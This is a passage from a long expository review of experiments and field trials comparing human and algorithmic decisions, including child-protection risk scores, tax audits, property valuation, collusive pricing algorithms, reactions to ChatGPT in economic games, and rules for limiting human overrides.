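It is also defensible to visit A and B because those children are in the most danger, as some people would, even if the visits prevent less harm. Some of the resistance to algorithms may come from a dislike of choosing visits by how much harm they prevent. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when the trade-off is a moral one.

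### A risk score for child-protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a child-protection risk score with a sample of 4,681. In the county studied, three or four teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of abuse or neglect. They have a few minutes for each report and send an investigator to about 30% of families. A machine-learning algorithm used past records that the workers could already see to score each child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20. The score therefore predicted a later decision by the child-protection system, not the harm to the child or the benefit of a visit.

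Teams could look up the score for a random subset of families, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. They could ignore the score, so they still made the decisions themselves, with the score as an aid.

Access to the score did not change the share of families that teams investigated. But among children whose teams had access, injury-related hospitalisations were 6 percentage points (29%) lower. A broader index of harm, which also included abuse and neglect recorded by doctors, was 0.06 standard deviations lower.

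Compared with teams that lacked the score, teams that had it investigated children with more reported injuries and more past harm, whatever the child's score. They did not simply send more investigators to high-scoring children. The children they decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no measurable increase in harm.

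The teams' written notes suggest how a score built from familiar records could help. Teams with the score paid more attention to every child in the report, to which adult had custody, and to new information in the call. The gains were largest in complex cases. Grimon and Mills think workers spent less effort piecing together the family's history and so could focus more on the current allegation. The workers had contributed to the tool's design and knew what it left out. That may be why they used it to look for contextual information, while the radiologists counted the same evidence twice.

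The size of the effect is hard to explain by redirected investigations alone. Six fewer children in every hundred went to hospital with an injury, but teams investigated only about thirty in a hundred. Even if the score had redirected all thirty investigations, each would have had to protect an additional 0.2 children from such an injury on average. The score probably redirected far fewer. Either the true effect is smaller than 29%, or the score also helped in other ways, for example by improving the follow-up steps that teams write down for each case.

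The trial was preregistered, and its main outcomes come from hospital records, which the social workers did not write. Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues, co-led the research programme that included the trial. The same pool of about 170 workers handled families with and without the score, so seeing scores for some families could have influenced how they handled the others and made the measured effect too small.

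### Following the score mechanically

No group in the trial tested full automation, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result the score could have achieved alone. The assisted teams did at least this well on harm to children, though the estimate is imprecise. They did better on equity, because the score alone would have created disparities in how often Hispanic and low-income families faced an investigation.

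A county could also require an investigation whenever the score passes a threshold, as Allegheny County does. Grimon and Mills conclude that such a rule would probably not help in the county they studied. Workers who saw the scores could identify some high-scoring children who later came to little harm. A visit cannot prevent more harm than a child would otherwise suffer, so sending investigators to these children would have used up limited capacity and prevented little harm.

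This is good evidence against replacing these teams with this score. A score trained to predict the benefit of an investigation might do better alone, but the trial did not test one.

### When officials can depart from the list

Child-protection workers improved on the score when they departed from it, but restaurant inspectors in Boston did not improve on their rankings by departing from them. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways to choose restaurants for hygiene inspections: the inspectors' own judgment, a ranking by the average number of past violations, and a ranking from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

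The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reports that both algorithms predicted substantially better but that decisions did not improve. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to pursue other goals of the department, without improving outcomes. If the ranked restaurants would yield eight violations per visit and the inspectors' own choices five (invented numbers), a department that followed the ranking in a fifth of its visits would average only 5.6. A more sophisticated algorithm would not have solved this problem, since even the simple average of past violations predicted well. The researchers also interviewed 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable decision authority.

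In Senegal, tax inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors select half of the country's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm select the rest. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47% less tax evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

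The size of this shortfall has changed between versions of the study. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues gives 89% instead of 47%. In another abstract, Brockmeyer says that both sets of audits found similar amounts of evasion, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The 47% figure therefore deserves little confidence, although none of the versions shows the algorithm finding more evasion.

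The lower completion rate also reduces the amount detected per selected firm. If both lists were equally good, but inspectors completed 80% of their own audits and 63% of the algorithm's, the algorithm's selections would yield 21% less per firm. With completion rates of 40% and 23%, they would yield 43% less. A poor yield can therefore reflect the inspectors' cooperation as well as the quality of the list. Inspectors may also work harder on audits they chose themselves.

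Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that, for Italian sole proprietors, replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an equal number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. This figure comes from records of past audits, not a field trial, so it does not capture how inspectors would treat cases they had not chosen.

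Managers can also allocate scarce staff time better than an algorithm. In a Peruvian experiment on environmental enforcement, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) replaced managers' assignment of cases with an automated one, and the share completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the automated assignment ended this matching. An algorithm with data on case complexity might have made the same matches. Separately, suggesting a completion date raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

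### Dividing a tax burden

The Senegalese tax administration also took part in a trial where algorithms did much better than officials. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied property tax in Dakar, where the tax depends on a home's rental value and there are almost no reliable price records. Between 2021 and 2023, officials valued homes by their own judgment in 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods. In another 47, an algorithm set the values using satellite images and the officials' descriptions of each property. The researchers also applied a second algorithm, which used only location and built area, to these neighbourhoods. They compared the results with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

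| Who set the value | Average error compared with officials | Tax as a share of true value, most expensive fifth of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | – | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with officials' descriptions | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Algorithm with location and built area only | 56% smaller | 6.6% |

The tax code implies a rate of 8.6% for the most expensive fifth of homes. Officials undervalued these homes so much that their owners paid a lower rate than the 3.8% paid by owners of the cheapest fifth. The algorithm with less information did better because officials had entered wrong facts about the properties.

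Officials seem to have undervalued expensive homes more from lack of knowledge than from dishonesty, since they did the same in an exercise with photographs, where they had nothing to gain. In that exercise, they also valued a property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

The algorithms were trained on assessors' valuations, which gave them an advantage when assessors also supplied the benchmark. To check this, Knebelmann and colleagues tested the algorithms on properties outside the training data. Algorithms they trained on values from household surveys were less accurate but still beat the officials.

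Officials still did better on the cheapest homes, which they were less likely to overvalue. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest selective delegation for a government that especially wants to avoid overcharging poor owners. Officials would value the cheapest fifth of homes, and the algorithm that uses only location and built area would value the rest.

Knebelmann and colleagues compare their results with the audit trial and note that its auditors were highly skilled and its risk score was not trained on known cases of evasion. The Dakar algorithms were trained on thousands of examples of the value the government wanted to know. Cooperation probably mattered too, since an inspector still has to carry out an audit, while a valuation is complete once the algorithm produces it.

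### Letting an algorithm redistribute earnings

There is no benchmark, like the market value of a property, for how two people should share their earnings. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) let participants choose whether an algorithm or another person would divide their earnings.

Participants first earned money in three tasks. According to a 2022 summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, the tasks represented luck, effort and talent, which are central to major theories of fairness. The researchers then paired the participants, and the chosen decision-maker divided each pair's total earnings between them.

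Suppose Ana earned 30 tokens through effort, 10 through talent and none through luck, while Ben earned 10 through effort, 20 through talent and 50 through luck. At least four divisions of their 120 tokens follow a recognisable principle:

| Principle | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what they earned | 40 | 80 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 |
| Split only the earnings from luck | 65 | 55 |
| Split the earnings from luck and talent | 70 | 50 |

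Giving Ana 20 and Ben 100 would follow none of them.

To test for bias, Chugunova and Luhan grouped participants by the painting they chose. In some versions of the experiment, a human decision-maker had information about these groups and could favour someone from their own. If Ben belonged to the decision-maker's group and Ana did not, Ben could hope to benefit from discrimination that Ana had reason to fear. The instructions presented the algorithm as unbiased. The researchers expected a human to be more popular when bias was impossible, and the algorithm to be more popular when someone might face discrimination or could not predict whom a bias would favour.

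Over 63% of participants chose the algorithm, whether or not the human could be biased, so fear of discrimination doesn't seem to explain the preference. But the possible bias was based on a shared taste in paintings, which is a weak reason to expect favouritism. The result is therefore a poor guide to how people would choose if they feared racism from a manager. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm.

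After learning the result, participants rated human and algorithmic decisions as equally fair but were slightly more satisfied with the human ones. They were happier when they received more money. They accepted divisions that differed from their own ideal if these followed some fairness principle, but reacted very negatively to divisions that followed none, which the experiment's simple algorithm was more likely to produce.

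Chugunova and Luhan say that this partly explains the lower satisfaction with the algorithm, but they also say that the difference in satisfaction did not depend on the division it imposed, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Because participants had a say in who decided, those who rated human decisions may also have differed from those who rated algorithmic ones. The preference for the algorithm before the decision is therefore a more reliable result than the lower satisfaction with it afterwards.

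People may also accept an algorithm that divides up work. Chugunova and Luhan cite a field experiment by Bai and colleagues in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Workers thought the computer's lists were fairer, and their picking efficiency was almost 20% higher with them.

### Choosing between decision-makers with known error rates

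Chugunova and Luhan's participants could not compare error rates because no division was objectively correct. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) gave respondents error rates. About 9,000 Americans compared invented decision-makers for either bail or bank loans. Each respondent saw ten pairs, each made up of two humans, two algorithms or one of each.

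For each decision-maker, respondents saw either the rate of crime after mistaken releases or the rate of loan defaults. They also saw its false positive rates, meaning how often it wrongly detained people or refused them loans, separately for white people and people from minorities. All these rates varied at random. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the gap between the two false positive rates. The next table shows how much one additional percentage point on each measure reduced the probability that respondents chose that decision-maker.

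| One point worse on | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| False positives among minorities | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| False positives among white people | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

Respondents thus cared about wrongful decisions against either group but gave little extra weight to the gap between the groups. In the bail scenario, closing a gap of 20 points mattered about as much to them as lowering both false positive rates by 3 points. Some might have overlooked the gap because they had to work it out themselves, but those who spent longer on the survey or had a college degree gave it no more weight. Respondents' priorities were in the same order whether a human or an algorithm made the decisions, so they did not hold algorithms to a special standard of fairness.

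Respondents choosing between a human and an algorithm chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail and 4.3 points more often for loans, although both types performed equally well on average. Bansak and Paulson calculate that an algorithm would close this gap in the bail scenario if its crime rate were 8 points lower, and that no reduction in unfairness alone would be enough. The required improvements may be smaller. Each one-point reduction in the algorithm's crime rate raises its share of choices by 1.1 points, as the table shows, and lowers the human's share by the same amount, so a reduction of about 3.5 points would close the 7.6-point gap. By the same reasoning, reducing unfairness by about 19 points would also be enough, and this is possible because unfairness in the bail scenario could be as high as 40 points.

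The average preference for humans also hides opposing views. In the bail scenario, about 40% of respondents believed that, in the real world, humans are both fairer and better at preventing crime, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About a third believed this of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time.

### Why stated aversion and informed choices differ

Respondents preferred humans only slightly in these choices, whereas strong majorities preferred a human in the survey by Kaiser and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from what respondents knew about performance. When people aren't given error rates, their view of who should decide depends partly on who they think decides better, which they judge from their existing beliefs about algorithms. Bansak and Paulson's results show that those beliefs still matter when error rates are available, perhaps because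 some respondents don't fully trust the figures.

The conjoint design may also make the preference for humans look weaker than it is. Respondents saw a small table of performance figures ten times in a row, which encouraged them to compare numbers, whereas voters and defendants rarely see such a table.

The priorities people state can also differ from those their choices reveal. When Bansak and Paulson asked respondents in the bail scenario for their top priority, 26% named fairness and 20% named a low rate of false positives, but false positives mattered far more in their choices. Respondents may support fairness in principle but be unwilling to give up much for it, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected.

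Taxpayers in Dakar showed no general aversion to algorithms either. Knebelmann and colleagues showed them hypothetical tax bills with randomly varied amounts and valuation methods. Their willingness to pay did not differ significantly depending on whether an official or an algorithm had valued the property. After learning that the algorithm made the tax more equitable, they showed a modest preference for it. Because the bills were hypothetical, this is weaker evidence about whether people would actually pay.

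People's views of algorithms could also depend on their role in the decision. In Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, participants judged people who chose a decision-maker for a third party, and punished those who chose an algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose who would divide their own money, and most preferred the algorithm. Someone may condemn an official for leaving a moral decision to a machine and still want a machine to decide their own case.

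Attitudes may also depend on the alternative to the algorithm, which is not always a human expert. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents about ways to allocate scarce help in schools, and compared algorithms with administrative rules, lotteries, petitions from families and professional judgment. A parent who trusts a school counsellor more than an algorithm may still prefer the algorithm to a lottery, and a survey that offers only a human or an algorithm would not measure the second preference.

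## Decisions that affect other people in games and markets

The child-protection office wanted to help every family on its list but lacked the staff, whereas a firm that lets an algorithm set its prices is not trying to help its customers. If the algorithm earns more by charging more, the firm gains and the buyers lose, so the decision-maker's payoff is a poor measure of welfare.

### Two firms and sixty buyers

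In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) built a market in which two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit, will pay at most 4 talers (the experiment's currency) and buy from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, each firm gets half the buyers. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5.

| Price at both firms | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain | Total |
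|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 240 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 1 | 30 | 180 | 240 |

The buyers' gain is what they were willing to pay minus what they paid. The combined gain of buyers and firms never changes here, so a higher price only moves money from buyers to firms. In most real markets, a higher price would also make some buyers go without the product, and firms would not gain what those buyers lost.

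If both firms charge 4, either can cut its price to 3, take all sixty buyers and earn 180 instead of 120. The threat of retaliation in the next round may deter it. Keeping prices high this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion.

The algorithm in the experiment had learned to collude by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and gradually updates its estimate of the long-run reward from each. Training against other algorithms in simulated markets had produced a simple rule. The algorithm charges 4 in the first round. After that, it charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise.

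If a rival undercuts this algorithm by charging 3, the rival earns 180 in that round. The algorithm then drops to 1, and if the rival does the same, each firm earns 30 and the algorithm returns to 4. The rival has then earned 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable as long as the game is likely enough to continue, and in the experiment the chance of another round was always 95%. If both firms use the algorithm, they charge 4 in every round and their customers gain nothing.

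### Outsourced and recommended prices

The 300 participants, in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, were 24 years old on average. Each played five games of unpredictable length, with a new rival each time. A hundred set every price themselves. Another hundred could outsource their prices at the start of each game, and the algorithm then set every price until that game ended. The rest could ask for recommendations, which appeared in the price field, and could override them in any round. All participants had first practised against the algorithm, and those who could use it also saw what its users had earned in an earlier experiment.

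| | No algorithm | Outsourcing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake, first game | – | 70% | 86% |
| Uptake, last game | – | 47% | 77% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, last game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

As with the forecasters in Zurich, more people chose the algorithm when they could change its output. Uptake fell over time in both groups.

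In the first game, outsourcing led to much higher prices than people set without an algorithm, which is the effect competition authorities worry about. By the last game, people without an algorithm had learned to keep prices high on their own, and the recommendation and outsourcing groups both charged less than they did. This difference is solid for recommendations but less certain for outsourcing, where a regression finds a significant gap in the last game (p < 0.05) and a rank test comparing groups of ten participants does not (p = 0.11). Average prices over all five games also did not differ significantly between outsourcing and no algorithm. The safer conclusion is that outsourcing did not keep prices up, rather than that it lowered them.

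At a price of 2.22 instead of 3.12, buyers together gain 54 talers more per round and each firm earns 27 less.

### How human control lowered prices

When both firms outsourced pricing to the algorithm, the price was 4 in every round. But after the first game, both firms did so in only about a quarter of the markets in the outsourcing group. In about half, one firm used the algorithm and a person set the other's prices.

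In 44 of 127 such mixed markets, the person went through a cycle: undercut the algorithm, charge 1 while it retaliated, then undercut it again. If the person undercuts at 3, the average results per round are:

| | Both firms stay at 4 | Undercutting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sets prices | 120 | 105 |
| Firm with the algorithm | 120 | 15 |
| Buyers | 0 | 120 |

The person gives up 15 talers a round and reduces the rival's earnings by 105. Normann and colleagues infer that these participants cared more about beating their rival than about their own earnings. This is plausible because the participants had practised against the algorithm and knew it was meant to be unexploitable, but the experiment did not measure this motive separately. Some may have noticed only that 180 is more than 120, though buyers benefit whichever explanation is right.

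Firms that outsourced and faced a rival using this strategy earned 21 talers per round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. These low earnings probably discouraged people from outsourcing again, although on average those who outsourced earned more than those who didn't, whatever their rival chose.

Recommendations failed to sustain high prices for a different reason, which was that participants often did not follow them. In 62% to 72% of the markets in that group, both participants had asked for recommendations, yet the average price in those markets was only about 2.5. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, participants followed it 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game.

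Participants also kept prices down by charging more than the algorithm recommended. After one firm has undercut the other, the algorithm recommends a price of 1 until both firms have charged it in the same round. In 32% to 43% of cases, participants charged more than that. They may have wanted to end the price war, but charging 2 or 3 prolonged the period in which the algorithm recommended 1 to both firms. These periods lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and one lasted 39. After the first such period in a market, participants followed the recommendation to go back to 4 only 37% of the time.

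In markets where both participants had asked for recommendations, Normann and colleagues report an average profit of 69 talers per firm and round. If both had followed every recommendation, each would have earned 120. The override value for each firm was therefore about −51 talers per round, while the buyers gained about 103. Whether a price of 4 is a correct decision or an error depends on whose losses the calculation includes. A firm that measures its staff's overrides by profit will want to stop overrides like these, even though they help its customers.

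This doesn't show that human control reliably protects buyers. The participants kept prices low because they coordinated badly or wanted to win, and experienced managers might do neither. Buyers are worst off if both firms automate fully, and field data fit this. Normann and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found higher margins where two local competitors both used a pricing algorithm, but not where only one did.

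### Playing against someone's chatbot

A participant who undercut the pricing algorithm took money from the person who had chosen it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, looked for similar behaviour towards a general-purpose chatbot. About 2,900 people recruited online played five two-player games for money. In each interaction, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the payoff, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly cost that player money.

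In some versions of the experiment, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over for the player. In others, the player could delegate to it, either openly or in secret. If its use was open, the partner made one decision for playing against a person and another for playing against ChatGPT. If its use was secret, the partner made a single decision without knowing which they would face.

The games were:

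- **Ultimatum game:** one player proposes how to divide 10 units, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything.
- **Trust game:** a sender can give up 2 units, which become 6 for the receiver, who decides how many to return.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** both get 5 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8.
- **Stag hunt:** both get 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5.
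- **Coordination game:** each player picks one of five planets, and both get 5 if they match and 2 if they don't. Most people pick Earth.

| Decision | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game, lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game, sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, units returned | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 56% | 49% |
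| Stag hunt, cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game, picked Earth | 69% | 60% |

These differences are all statistically significant. When ChatGPT's use was hidden, however, people behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate. The method may explain part of this contrast, because people who must give separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT may feel encouraged to make them differ.

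Players delegated 38% of decisions when their partner would know and 41% when their partner would not (p = 0.010). They may have foreseen the worse treatment, but the difference was only three percentage points, so the prospect probably did not worry them much. Letting players personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their preferences did not improve how partners treated it.

### What the welfare index counts

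The researchers summarised these decisions in one number. In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, the preprint of the study, it is called a welfare index:

$$W = \frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{o}{5} + \frac{m}{5} + t + \frac{r}{6} + c_1 + c_2 + k\right)$$

Here *o* is the offer in the ultimatum game and *m* the lowest acceptable offer, both capped at 5, and *r* is the amount returned in the trust game. The other variables are 1 if the player made the choice and 0 if not: *t* for sending money, $c_1$ and $c_2$ for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and *k* for picking Earth. When chance decided whether ChatGPT took over, the index was 0.69 towards people and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. When the other player had chosen to delegate, the gap was wider, with 0.71 towards people and 0.63 towards ChatGPT.

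The plus sign before *m*, which treats a higher threshold as better, is debatable. If one player offers 3 and the other accepts nothing below 4, all 10 units are lost. Dvorak and colleagues count a high threshold as good because being willing to reject unfair offers may uphold a norm of fairness that is beneficial in the long run. But the participants got no feedback between games, so rejections could not have had this effect during the experiment.

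The main result doesn't depend on that choice, because people set slightly higher thresholds for ChatGPT, which raises ChatGPT's score. The averages in the table give a gap between people and ChatGPT of 0.060 with the index as it stands, 0.063 if high thresholds count as bad, and 0.075 without the ultimatum game. The researchers also report a significant loss in both alternative versions.

A more serious problem is that the index measures people's choices, not the money that results from them. It counts a loss when a player sent ChatGPT nothing in the trust game or chose a planet other than Earth, but that player may have lost no money, because ChatGPT returned little and rarely picked Earth.

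The preprint reports a 6% fall in expected payoffs. The researchers calculated this by matching the decisions people made when facing ChatGPT with each other, as if two people were playing together and each wrongly believed the other was a chatbot. This isolates the human reaction but leaves out ChatGPT's own decisions. When the 2025 version includes those decisions, average payoffs rise in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, fall in the coordination game, and shift towards the receiver in the trust game.

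The prisoner's dilemma shows how a worse reaction and a higher average can go together. ChatGPT always cooperated in it, so the expected payoffs follow from the cooperation rates in the table:

| Who plays | Player with ChatGPT | Partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | – | 4.37 |
| ChatGPT, if the partner cooperated as with a person | 3.24 | 6.32 | 4.78 |
| ChatGPT, with the partner's actual cooperation | 2.96 | 6.53 | 4.75 |

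ChatGPT's generous choices raise the average by about 0.4 units, and the partner's colder response lowers it by only 0.03. But that generosity reduces the payoff of the person who delegated, who ends up with less than half of what the partner gets. Delegation here helps the other player and harms the one who delegates, the reverse of the pricing example.

People did trust ChatGPT less, cooperate with it less and offer it less, but the evidence does not support the broader claim that its use reduced welfare, at least if welfare means the players' total payoffs. The published version is more careful and refers to a "payoff index" and adverse reactions.

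### Newer evidence on how people treat AI users

These games used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. About half the participants had used ChatGPT before, and they did not treat it any better than the others did. However, participants had no chance to learn how it plays during the experiment. People who have worked with chatbots for years may react differently.

The basic pattern predates chatbots. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey by March of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. Design also seems to matter. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Wang and colleagues let people communicate with a language model before a prisoner's dilemma and found high mutual cooperation when the researchers had told the model to care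 about fairness.

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) studied how people react to others who use AI for their own work. Some participants counted emojis in pictures for a £1 bonus, and some of them could get correct answers from a language model. Afterwards, 491 people in the UK could spend up to 40 pence of their own money to destroy these bonuses, with each penny destroying 5 pence. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for all five tasks.

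Participants gained nothing by destroying the money, and unlike in the pricing market, no buyer gained either. Some people in such experiments destroy money without any grievance, so the 36% is not all a reaction to AI. Stronger evidence of such a reaction is that participants destroyed more of a worker's money the more that worker had actually used the model. Workers who said they had not used it lost more than those whom participants could see had not, so being honest did little to protect them. The experiment doesn't repeat the one with ChatGPT, since here the AI user had finished the work and nobody was negotiating with a machine, but it does show that some people will pay to punish the use of AI.

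### Handing over a moral choice

People also delegate decisions that don't put their own money at stake. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants chose between two donations: a mosquito net for one child, which was the default, or vitamin A supplements for seven children. Some could delegate the choice to an AI and others to another participant, or they could choose themselves. The researchers did not tell them how, or how well, the AI or the other participant would decide.

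In the first study, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the human. In the second, which had larger samples from Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the human.

Asked for their reasons in the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, while only 4% said this of the human. This sounds like confidence in the AI. But in the second study, the researchers also varied at random whether the donation was real or hypothetical:

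| | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated to the human | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI's ability (1–5), if the AI was on offer | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Rating of AI's ability (1–5), if the human was on offer | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People rated the AI higher only if they could hand it a decision they would otherwise be responsible for, even though the AI was no more capable when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech conclude that some participants adjusted their beliefs to justify delegating. Participants who delegated also felt less responsible, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI than to a human.

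Beliefs shifted by only 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and the average rating stayed below the midpoint. People who delegated to the AI rated its ability about 0.7 points higher than others did, so many of them may have believed in it. Effort may also explain part of the result, because delegating a real donation saved participants a difficult choice, while those with a hypothetical donation never had to choose a charity. But effort can't explain why participants became less willing to delegate to a human.

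Delegation probably changed little for the children, since the AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. Delegation may harm others more when the person who delegates profits from a ruthless decision. In an experiment by Hamman and colleagues, also cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who could choose a human agent to share money for them tended to pick the agents who would give away the least.

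High uptake is weak evidence that people trust an algorithm, because they may have other reasons to delegate. In the games with ChatGPT, participants who delegated also didn't have to justify their decision in writing. Low uptake is also ambiguous when other people are involved, because a participant who refused the pricing algorithm may have thought it worked well but feared that a rival would undercut it. If loan officers start to accept more of an algorithm's refusals, the bank can't tell from this whether they believe the scores or are glad to have something to blame. It would learn more by paying them to predict how often the algorithm is right, because making a prediction doesn't relieve them of responsibility for any applicant.

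## Rules for when a human may intervene

A bank can limit or screen its loan officer's overrides of algorithmic scores, send her only some of the files, or change what she sees before she decides. These are alternatives to letting her overrule every score or none, and each is meant to keep her good overrides and stop the bad ones.

Suppose override *i* would improve the expected result by $v_i$, which is negative if the override does harm. Full automation gives up all overrides, for a total gain of zero, while a free right to override gains the sum of all the $v_i$. A rule that lets through the overrides in group *A* and blocks those in group *B* beats both if

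$$\sum_{i \in A} v_i > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in B} v_i < 0$$

leaving aside the cost of running it. The overrides it lets through must do good in total, and those it blocks must do harm.

### Limiting the number of overrides

When the number of overrides is limited, the worker decides which ones to keep. Suppose a worker who restocks a vending machine wants less of five products than the algorithm ordered, and the five changes are worth 8, 5, −2, −4 and −10. If he makes all five, he loses 3. If he may make only two and picks the best, he gains 13. If he picks two at random, he loses 1.2 on average, which is better than free override but worse than full automation, where he loses nothing. A limit therefore does better than both only if workers can tell which of their overrides are good.

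In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit in a randomised field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer. The retailer runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and uses an AI system to decide how to restock them. Workers may have information about a machine that the system lacks, but their changes also contain bias and noise. One group could not override the system, another could override it freely, and a third could make at most two downward changes per machine.

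| Rule | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Zhao and colleagues find that workers chose better products to override when they could make only two changes. This limit preserved about two-thirds of the inventory reduction and avoided the loss of sales. The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. In a simulation, a limit tailored to the situation raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but that rule has not been tested in the field.

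Holding less stock saves much only if stock is expensive to hold. Suppose a machine holds €1,000 of goods at a cost of 2% a month and sells €3,000 a month at a 30% margin. Compared with full automation, free overrides would save 39 cents a month in holding costs but lose almost €11 of profit. Limited overrides would save 26 cents, which a 0.03% fall in sales would cancel. The limit looks clearly better than free overrides, but its advantage over full automation depends on how much unsold stock costs, for example through spoilage, and on sales not having fallen even slightly.

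### Screening overrides before they take effect

A company can also judge each override before allowing it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studied this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Each week an algorithm forecasts demand and sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers can override it only with a deeper discount, which then applies in every country. These overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

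The researchers ranked managers' price overrides by how their profit margins were forecast to compare with those at the algorithm's prices. In a pilot with about 33,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked the worse-ranked half of the overrides for randomly chosen groups of products over 15 days. Managers in the pilot did not know about the experiment. In the main experiment, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group.

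| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, worse-ranked half | +36% | −65% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Main experiment, all | +15% | −39% | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
| Main experiment, worse-ranked half | +15% | −27% | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |
| Main experiment, better-ranked half | +15% | −50% | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |

(All rows cover only products with overrides. The price effects are converted from logarithms, so they are a little larger than the percentages in the paper.)

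The ranking identified overrides in which managers knew something useful, since blocking the better-ranked ones cut the company's profit on those products by about a third. The figures from the main experiment imply that blocking only the worse-ranked half would have raised total profit on products with overrides by about 5% compared with free override, with an interval from about −4% to +13%. The main experiment is therefore good evidence that screening overrides this way beats full automation, but the evidence that it beats free override comes mostly from the pilot.

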